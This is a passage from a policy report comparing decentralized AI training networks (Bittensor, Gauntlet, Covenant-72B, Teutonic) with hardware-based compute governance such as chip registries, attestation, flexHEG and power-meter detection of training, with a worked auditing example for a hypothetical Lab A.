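Most of the evidence comes from Bittensor, a network made up of subnets, which are separate markets for different kinds of AI work. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* reports that in early 2025 miners and validators each received 41% of newly issued tokens and the subnet's creator received 18%. The miners who did the work therefore received less than half of the new tokens.

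### Gauntlet, step by step

Gauntlet is a scoring system that its developers first ran on Bittensor in 2025. The miners all keep copies of one model and improve it together in rounds. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes a round as follows:

1. Each miner gets its own portion of the training data. It trains on this, compresses the resulting changes to the weights into an update, and uploads the update to cloud storage before a deadline. The key for reading it is on the blockchain.
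2. A validator runs quick checks on many miners. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the miner's copy of the model must be no more than about three steps out of line with the validator's. Each failure cuts part of the miner's score by a quarter.
3. The validator picks a few miners at random (five a round in the first run). It measures the model's loss before and after applying a scaled-down version of each miner's update, both on that miner's own data and on other data.
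4. These results jump about from round to round, so the validator ranks the five miners and adjusts a running rating for each, much as chess players gain and lose rating points. It multiplies the rating by a measure of how consistently the miner's updates help more on its own data than elsewhere.
5. The validator converts the scores into shares of the pay and posts them on the blockchain. The updates of the 15 top-scoring miners, all with equal weight, change the shared model.

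Comparing how much an update helps on a miner's own data and on other data guards against copying. A miner could download and submit someone else's update, or submit one update from several accounts. But a copied update comes from training on different data, so it should help no more on the copier's portion than on other data, and the copier's score should fall towards zero.

The pay formula is

share of pay = (score − lowest score)² ÷ sum of the same quantity for all miners

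If three miners score 30, 20 and 10, subtracting the lowest score leaves 20, 10 and 0, and squaring gives 400, 100 and 0, so they receive 80%, 20% and none of the reward. The formula makes earnings much more unequal than the scores. The designers square the scores to discourage miners from splitting into several accounts, since they would rather have one miner with ten GPUs than ten miners with one each. Splitting into two accounts still earns more if each keeps more than about 71% of the original account's lead over the lowest scorer, because 2 × 0.71² is just over 1.

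Gauntlet's first run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. It scored about the same as a conventionally trained model on three standard tests (51.0% against 51.0%, 71.4% against 71.9%, and 59.2% against 58.9%). Miners could process more data than the standard script required, and Gauntlet did not measure how much they used, so the developers could only estimate the total at 100–200 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

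The developers simulated three miners. The one that trained on twice as much data earned a clearly higher rating, and the one whose model had fallen behind earned a lower one. They did not simulate copying. Several validators normally score the miners, and Bittensor combines their results, but in this first version only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top miners and the official copy of the model.

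### Larger runs

The same developers, now called Covenant AI, later used Gauntlet for a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and was open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s. The miners trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates that they had compressed more than 146-fold.

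On average, 24.4 miners submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The system accepted at most 20 per round, which explains only part of the difference. An average round had about three empty places and seven or eight unused updates, so the validator must have rejected some for other reasons. The averages don't show whether those rejections were due to honest faults or cheating.

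At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change hands. But one person can also hold several accounts, so the true number could be higher or lower. Participation fell short of expectations partway through, and the developers had to extend the training schedule.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several of the other tests.

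Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody can join a network if it requires eight B200s, which cost around $50 an hour. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which runs a rival subnet, but $1,200 a day is plainly more than most volunteers can afford. Macrocosmos instead splits one model among many machines, so that each participant needs only one GPU. For Orion-100B, it spread a 100-billion-parameter model over 48 single-GPU machines in five American data centres. The run was not open to the public, and Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days because of the cost.

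Other networks admit only approved participants, which reduces the need to catch cheats. Nous Research used this approach to train the 40-billion-parameter model Consilience on its Psyche network, and Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1 on at most 112 H100 GPUs.

| Run | Who took part | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by the 6ND formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's first run | Anyone | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ |
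| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, on Psyche | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos's own test | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. Consilience took nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests in the comparison by Lidin and colleagues. Consilience got 24.2% on MMLU, a test with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. A scheme that rewarded FLOP would have paid Psyche's participants, who trained Consilience, far more than INTELLECT-1's participants for a weaker model.

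*AIArena* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform where people contribute models and computing power, and a consensus mechanism on the ledger sets their rewards. The team ran it on a public test version of the Base blockchain, where tokens have no cash value. The trial showed that the software works, but it is weak evidence about how people behave when real money is at stake.

### The distance to the frontier

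Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest internet runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier models such as Grok 4. The top of that range is slightly above Covenant-72B's total, so Covenant-72B probably, but not certainly, holds the record. Its total is about 2,000 times smaller than that of training runs close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and 21 times smaller than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

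Epoch AI estimated the Covenant network's throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. The gap may be wider, because applying the 6ND formula to the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report gives only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for 20 miners. That would make the data centre nearly 4,000 times faster.

Internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by running at its peak for 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable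 of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This shows how much people will invest to earn tokens, but Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train language models.

Training over the internet also tends to need more compute for the same result, because training is less efficient when machines rarely exchange updates. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of machines to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Extending the trend suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. An open network would therefore have a lower efficiency ratio than a company that trained an equally good model in one building.

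### Copying, hoarded models and attacks

Most reports of cheating come from the people who built the networks, who usually describe a remedy but seldom say how often the cheating happened.

Bittensor's Subnet 9 began as a contest in which each miner trained a complete model and published it. Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM pretraining* that the best model received 96% of the weight in the rewards. Since every model was public, a miner could have downloaded the leading one, changed it slightly and collected the reward. The subnet therefore ranked a newer model above an older one only if it was better by a minimum margin. It also recorded a fingerprint of each model on the blockchain to establish who owned it.

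*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* reports that the large prize also encouraged "model hoarding", which concerns models rather than chips. Macrocosmos responded by having the miners train one shared model and paying each in proportion to its work. It opened this system to the public in June 2025 with a target of 15 billion parameters, but Cruz recounts that overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The company switched to a model a tenth of the size and ran more than 700 controlled experiments before it attempted Orion-100B. A public version called Train at Home is running, but Cruz concedes that its speed and learning need further work. Paying in proportion to work may well have reduced hoarding, but nobody has yet shown that the system can train a large model while open to the public.

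On Gauntlet, a miner could ruin a round by sending an enormous update that outweighed all the others. The developers now rescale updates so that none can dominate. They report that this greatly reduced the damage in the first run but give no figure. There are no published detection rates for copied updates or duplicate accounts.

Validators can cheat too, by copying one another's scores instead of testing the miners. Bittensor pays validators partly for agreeing with the stake-weighted majority, so copying is profitable. *Bittensor Protocol* suggests discouraging this by tying more of their pay to agreement. That seems likely to backfire, since someone who copies the majority will always agree with it. A better remedy would be secret test cases with known answers, like those Zhao and colleagues propose for checking training runs.

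### Who holds the stake

The most detailed measurements of concentration also come from *Bittensor Protocol*, which covers 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Lui and Sun, who wrote it, work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and Sun also co-wrote *AIArena*. This makes them competitors of Bittensor, but they used public records that anyone can check.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake. A group that small could easily collude, but these figures are not evidence that any did. Many miners held hardly any stake, which exaggerates the inequality, but among validators alone the top 1% still held 65% of the stake on average.

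Bittensor's average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98, close to the maximum, but its average HHI was about 1,380, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The Gini coefficient includes thousands of nearly empty wallets, whereas the HHI mostly reflects how the largest holders compare with one another. A scheme that published only the HHI would therefore make Bittensor look fairly healthy.

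Miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.50–0.80) than with their performance scores (0.10–0.30). Lui and Sun conclude that wealth drives earnings. Earnings may also partly drive wealth, because the network pays miners in the token they stake and successful miners can keep what they earn. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. On past data, the cap increased the number of wallets needed for a majority, but a rich holder could get round it by splitting their stake across several wallets. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, and there seems to be no comparable study of the new rules.

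### Covenant's departure

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending its subnets' rewards and selling tokens at damaging moments. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

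Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales changed their rewards just as anyone's trades would. He did not answer the claim about control of upgrades.

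Even if Steeves is right on every point he addressed, a training team's income depended partly on token trading, not only on the measured value of its work. The argument was over who could change the rules, which an accurate ledger does not settle. No one disputed the blockchain's records. Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens so that investors would get a warning before an owner left. This would protect investors but would not change who approves upgrades.

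### Accepted models without a compute figure

Steeves then rebuilt Covenant's old subnet as a contest called Teutonic. *Teutonic is live*, an article on the news site TAO Daily, quotes him as saying it would train a trillion-parameter model. Teutonic's first published model has 8.6 billion parameters.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes how the contest worked. Miners took the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked and submitted the result. A program then tested the old and new models on the same passages, which it chose using a fingerprint from the blockchain. The challenger won only if the test showed, with 99.9% confidence, that its loss was lower by at least 0.0015.

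Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won their duels. At the confidence level required to win, chance alone should have produced no more than about two wins. The organisers judged the 191st winner to be the best model, so the last twelve apparently won without being better overall. The best model averaged 62.3% on eleven tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. The organisers have not named the twelve datasets behind the contest or published a check for whether the training data contained test questions.

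Teutonic has the strictest published acceptance test of these networks and a full count of accepted models, but it has no record of compute. Without one, nobody can calculate its efficiency ratio or tell how much computing went into the 1,960 failed attempts.

### Do these networks spread power?

Pluralis Research, a start-up, uses the name Protocol Learning for training a model across a network of paid participants. Its proponents argue that it spreads power over AI among many people and makes development more transparent. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model by dividing its layers among machines, so that no machine needs to hold the whole model. It has also trained a slightly smaller model with volunteers.

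Critics respond that many token projects do their real computing off the blockchain and reproduce ordinary centralised services with a token attached. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, is one example. Allen and colleagues explain that a smart contract holds the buyer's money until delivery, but the service runs on the provider's servers and the provider sets the price. The buyer has to trust the provider about what ran there, as with any cloud company.

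The training networks disclose far more than a company such as OpenAI. Covenant AI published its model, including versions from partway through training, and other miners could download every update. But the evidence supports critics who say that power in these networks is concentrated. Covenant's miners needed data-centre hardware and exchanged their updates through one company's cloud storage, and a small number of wallets held most of Bittensor's stake.

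### Labs that never joined

Miners submit their updates because they earn nothing otherwise, and validators, which have copies of the same model, can test them. A company that trains a private model shares neither its updates nor its weights. Like the other checks on ledger entries, Gauntlet cannot detect unsubmitted work or idle chips.

The networks' penalties are also too weak to deter hoarding. A network can withhold tokens from a miner or drop its updates, but neither would trouble a company that earns its money from customers. Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent members, could simply leave.

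The training networks' experience is more useful for a voluntary pool like the one that keeps Lab A's ledger. If the forty-one institutions trained a model together, they could give each member its own data and test how every update affects the loss, as Gauntlet does. They would also need to record chip-hours, which Gauntlet does not, and publish how many updates they rejected and why.

The growth of these networks is a problem for regulators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep using their own data centres, which are more efficient. But it warns that if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres, regulators cannot enforce rules on models small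 enough to train over the internet. The upper limit for such models so far is roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on Covenant-72B.

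## Ledgers compared with controls on chips and data centres

A company can refuse to join a ledger, but it still has to buy chips, put them in a building and power them. Hardware-based compute governance means monitoring or enforcing rules at those steps. Some of these rules can apply to a company that has never agreed to report anything.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by maturity. The ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing engineering work but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) and "speculative". They come from a review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table shows the mechanisms that matter most for a compute ledger.

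| What it would establish | Method | Rating in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns which chips | Chip registry | Near-term | Proposed |
| Where a chip is | Timing of signals | Near-term | In an American bill |
| Who rents chips, and for how long | Cloud providers' records | Deployable | Providers keep them for billing |
| How much arithmetic a chip did | Tamper-resistant meter | Requires R&D | H100s have ordinary counters |
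| What a chip is and what software it runs | Attestation | Near-term; R&D for use between rival states | H100s have a commercial version |
| Whether a job kept to agreed rules | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Requires R&D | Design only |
| Whether a building is training a model | Power metering with other signals | Near-term | Tested in simulation |
| What is in the building | Physical inspection | Deployable | American officials check some exported chips |

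Most of the methods that are ready either record who has chips or block their supply. Ansari points out that the methods a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip, are the least mature.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and track it from factory to scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Starting at the factory is practical because so few factories make these chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 for chips in the 14-nanometre class and below. Every later sale or lease would add an entry naming both parties, so two labs could not claim the same serial numbers.

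CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended a smaller step. American officials would require a notice whenever somebody exported, re-exported or transferred ownership of a controlled AI chip. The notices would form a registry of chips outside the United States, but it would not cover chips in American data centres.

A registry goes out of date when somebody moves a chip without reporting it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected.

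One way to catch such moves is to time a chip's replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area.

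Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at CSET reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation (including satellite positioning and timing checks). Only timing checks and physical inspections met all the team's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Feldgoise still considers inspections a useful supplement and says timing checks have serious limitations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, also found the software version feasible and fairly cheap, and would combine it with a central registry. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up such a system and run it for several years.

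The United States may soon require something of this kind under the Chip Security Act, which would apply to advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism showing whether someone had diverted a chip. The mechanism could be a timing check or periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the wording doesn't require the audits to be unannounced.

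The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

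Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text four days later. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. As worded in March, however, the act would not count chips inside the United States, so it would help little in checking an American lab's total.

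A chip's location also does not show who can use it or what they do with it, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats the three separately. A chip can be in the right building while its owner rents it over the internet to somebody on another continent.

### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies already know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, because they bill for this use. They can also see how the chips are connected and how much power the chips draw. These records would cover companies that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which a registry of chip owners would largely miss.

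Software can use the same records to guess what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using a public dataset from an MIT computing cluster. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers with a reason to mislead. A provider's records also leave out companies with their own data centres, and no one adds up a customer's use across several providers.

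President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, was a step towards using such records. It told American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model. It also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Ansari regards the order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is practical, but adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies wanted to hide something.

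Export controls restrict the sale of chips, but lawmakers from both American parties argue that they do not adequately cover renting. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS, describes a bill that two of these lawmakers introduced in June 2026. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. These occasional warnings would not supply the routine figures on every large customer that a compute ledger needs.

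Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to check it.

### Meters and signatures on the chip

An H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, so they are good enough for a provider that wants to measure its own work honestly. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking someone who might cheat.

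A stronger design would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have enough room for protection against physical attack.

Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The approach also assumes that a few manufacturers continue to dominate. If other countries build comparable factories first, nobody will be able to insist that every advanced chip contains a meter.

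Attestation is more developed. An attestation is a signed statement from a chip or secure processor about what it is or what it ran. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report that another processor verifies. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's keys can tell from this report that the chip is a genuine H100 running approved software.

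That would stop Lab A from inventing serial numbers, but it would not show how much training the chips did. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would remove this limit. The limit matters a great deal because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Ansari's assessment a year later relies on the same report, so the limit may be out of date.

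### A sealed processor beside each chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor can record what it does and sign the record with a secret key.
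3. The processors in different enclosures exchange signed messages and combine their records. Together they can certify that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number.
4. If somebody has loaded rules onto the processor, it can also block work that breaks them. To keep the rules current, it could require a software update every three months, say, and stop the chip if none arrived.
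5. An attempt to open the enclosure wipes the key. The system could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

Step 3 has the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof, except that the verifier has to trust sealed hardware rather than mathematics. A flexHEG could also certify that a given set of chips had never trained a model above some threshold, which ledger entries cannot show.

The system does not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has published a figure for how much a chip would slow down if a second processor had to inspect all its traffic. Rival states would also have to trust the design, so Petrie and colleagues want it to be open source and the supply chain open to monitoring by everyone concerned.

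Ansari suggests that, to deter companies, the enclosures only need to cost more to break than the rules cost to obey. A state with excellent laboratories might still break them, but inspectors could catch it if the attack left traces. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle.

### A compute-accounting example

Compute accounting compares the compute that declared jobs explain with the total that the known chips could have delivered. Lab A, which owns 2,048 H100s but enters only the jobs it ran on 512 of them, makes a simple example. Suppose an auditor has counted the chips and seen the lab's billing records and maintenance logs for a 30-day month:

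| Use | Chips | Chip-hours | Hardware FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training entered on the ledger | 512 | 368,640 | 5.9 × 10²³, at 45% of peak |
| Serving customers | 768 | 552,960 | 3.9 × 10²³, at 20% of peak |
| Under repair | 128 | 92,160 | 0 |
| No explanation | 640 | 460,800 | Unknown |
| **All known chips** | **2,048** | **1,474,560** | **At most 5.25 × 10²⁴** |

The ceiling is 1,474,560 chip-hours. Declared jobs and repairs explain 69% of it, so Lab A has to account for the other 31%, which is equivalent to 640 chips running all month. If those chips were training a model at 45% of peak speed, they would have performed 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP that month, about one and a half times the total used to train Covenant-72B.

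The auditor has to start from chip-hours rather than FLOP. The declared jobs add up to 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would leave 81% of the 5.25 × 10²⁴ ceiling unexplained. Most of this gap would exist even if Lab A had declared everything, because chips never run at peak speed for a month.

There could be an innocent reason for the remainder. The chips may have been waiting for a registered run, or the lab may have forgotten to enter some experiments. A power meter can help to separate these cases. Suppose that a busy chip and its share of the cooling draw 1 kilowatt and an idle one draws 0.3. If the 640 chips were idle, the building would draw about 1,510 kilowatts:

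1,280 busy × 1 + 768 idle × 0.3 ≈ 1,510

If they were working, it would draw about 1,960. A reading near the lower figure could indicate hoarding, while one near the higher figure would mean Lab A had done a lot of work it never declared.

Real readings would be less clear. A 10% error either way in the auditor's prediction would be about 150 kilowatts, as much as 216 chips add when they go from idle to busy. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power use among the unsolved research problems. The auditor also has to check that the declared jobs needed the chip-hours claimed for them, for instance by re-running samples.

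The figure of 2,048 came from outside the ledger. Lab A's entries list serial numbers for 512 chips, which is only the minimum it could own. If the auditor used 512 as the ceiling, the declared training would account for every chip-hour and Lab A would pass. Members could require Lab A to declare its full stock, but Lab A would write that entry too. The count has to come from someone else, such as the seller, a registrar or an on-site inspector.

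Even a careful count misses chips that nobody knows about. If the 450,000 smuggled chips in Tavenner's article were all as fast as H100s, they could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than five times the compute of the largest training runs. Many of them were probably slower. Unknown chips would be even harder to find if training were spread across distant sites.

For this part of the job, Baker and colleagues rely largely on people. Three of the six layers of verification they describe are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need no new technology and could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because the results depend on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. The other three layers are security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors outside the chips.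 Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually verify compliance on its own, although the technical ones need substantial research first.

### Recognising training from a power meter

Total power use can show that chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a pattern that would distinguish the two. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange their results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve customers handle a constantly changing mix of requests and have no shared rhythm.

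The rhythm of a real training run drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes.

On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its detection rate was within 0.04 of the best that any test could achieve. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Inspectors could clamp it to the cable that supplies the building, so they would not have to trust the chips or the operator.

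Each test covered five minutes of readings. A day has 288 such periods, so at that rate a building that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre rather than testing a real one. They generated the training signal from a published model of power use, but built their own model of customer service and chose how much it fluctuated. They deliberately made it noisy so that the test would not be too easy. The main job accounted for 90% of the simulated AI workload's peak power, so the 96% does not carry over to Lab A, whose unexplained chips are less than a third of its total. Other computing with a similarly regular schedule would also set the method off, because it detects the schedule rather than training itself.

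This is still progress, because in April Ansari had found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The obvious next step would be a trial in a working data centre, with the operator's cooperation. The meter would be useful for indicating whether training took place in each period, but a ledger that needed a FLOP total would have to get it some other way.

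### Side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a particular design could do better or worse:

| | Shared ledger | Registries and cloud records | Controls inside chips | Sensors and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of non-participants | None | Customers of known sellers and cloud providers | Owners of chips that have the controls | Known buildings that inspectors can reach |
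| Root of trust | Enough honest keepers, plus whoever wrote the entry | Sellers, providers and the registrar | The chip's maker and its keys | Whoever installs and guards the sensors |
| Confidentiality | Poor unless entries are encrypted or kept to members | One body sees who has what | Potentially very good | Good for power readings, worse for inspections |
| Ability to enforce | Can take stakes and withhold rewards | Can refuse a sale or close an account | Could slow or stop a chip | Evidence only |
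| Ability to judge fairness | Applies a formula that members chose | None | None | None |
| Cost | Low for short entries, high for calculations on a public blockchain | Low, as many records exist | High, as owners need new chips | Moderate; some sensors fit existing buildings |
| Readiness | In use, but not for frontier training | Cloud records exist; a registry would need building | Basic attestation on sale; the rest needs research | Inspections are ready; training detection is experimental |

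Hardware controls have clearly better coverage than ledgers, and only controls inside the chip can physically prevent a forbidden run. However, hardware cannot determine whether compute is being used fairly. A sealed processor could certify that 640 chips had stood idle all month, but whether that was hoarding depends on what reserve the lab was entitled to and whether others had tried to rent the chips. People have to settle those rules, and a ledger lets every member see the same rule applied to the same figures.

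For the forty-one institutions that keep Lab A's ledger, the cheaper controls are probably enough. Purchase records would show the most compute each member could have, job scheduler logs would show what ran, and an occasional visit could confirm both. Rival states would need much stronger controls, since each would suspect the other's purchase records.

### Signed receipts on a ledger

Hardware can produce figures that are hard to falsify, while a ledger prevents anyone from changing them or showing different versions to different readers. Combining the two is therefore an obvious idea. Ansari describes a proposal to keep a worldwide registry of chips on a blockchain. If each chip also had a sealed processor like the ones Petrie and colleagues propose, the chips could sign receipts for their own work:

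1. The registry lists each chip's serial number, its owner and a public key, which anyone can use to check that chip's signature.
2. At the end of the month, each chip signs a receipt for the hours it ran and the hardware FLOP it performed. An idle chip signs a receipt for zero.
3. The owner posts the receipts, and a smart contract checks every signature.
4. The contract compares the receipts with the registry and lists any chips that have not reported.

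Lab A would have to post 2,048 receipts. If it posted 512, everyone would see that 1,536 were missing, because the registry would show how many were due. Re-running sampled steps could not have exposed this shortfall. A chip that never entered the registry would still go undetected.

A broken chip cannot sign receipts, so the lab would have to show that the 128 chips under repair were out of action. A company with a million chips could avoid posting a million receipts a month by posting a single Merkle root and revealing individual receipts on request. Auditors would then have to sample the receipts, because the contract could no longer check them all. If the exact totals were confidential, the company could post only a signed claim that it had stayed below its limit, which would be enough to enforce a cap but not to charge per FLOP.

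Receipts also require members to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lab. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's keys could sign any number of false receipts, and these would stay on the ledger. Members would need a way to mark stolen keys as invalid and to correct totals that included receipts signed with them.

### Chips that spend tokens

*Crypto-fed Computation*, a proposal on an online forum, would require a chip to pay before it can work, whereas in a receipt scheme the chip works first and reports afterwards. The proposal aims to let an outside body see how much computing is being done, to make large projects depend on that body's continuing consent, and to have chips go idle by default if their owners lose control of a system.

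In the simplest version, a group of chips has a blockchain wallet containing tokens called COMPUTE. To perform a certain number of operations, the chips must burn a certain number of tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. When the wallet is empty, the chips stop or run very slowly until somebody adds more tokens. Anyone can watch the wallet, so one body can monitor the chips while another supplies the tokens.

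Suppose one token permits 10¹⁸ FLOP and Lab A receives a million tokens for the month, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP. Its 2,048 chips together sustain about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second when training, so the tokens would last about 14 days with all the chips running, or about 28 days with half of them running. Lab A could also buy more tokens from somebody else.

The proposal also sketches two versions that work without a blockchain. In one, the chips exchange signed messages with a separate controller, which grants or refuses each request for more computing. In the other, the manufacturer builds a set of puzzles into each chip. Each answer works once and unlocks a fixed amount of computing, so the chip could do only a limited amount in its lifetime. The most elaborate version combines the blockchain, the controller and the puzzles. The chip burns tokens, and the controller sends the answers only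 after confirming the payment on the blockchain.

The author is not an expert in hardware design and expects that better schemes exist or will be invented. The blockchain version depends on a chip verifying that its tokens are really gone, and the author does not know how it could do this. They also worry that chips might request more permissions than they need and save them up.

Getting people to adopt locked chips looks even harder. The chips would cost more and give their owners less control, so few people would choose them without a subsidy or a law. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and persuading even one would be difficult. Anyone who wanted to avoid the lock could use ordinary chips, at least until those wore out or a government banned them. The author calls the plan "embryonic" and asks readers whether some technical problem rules it out.

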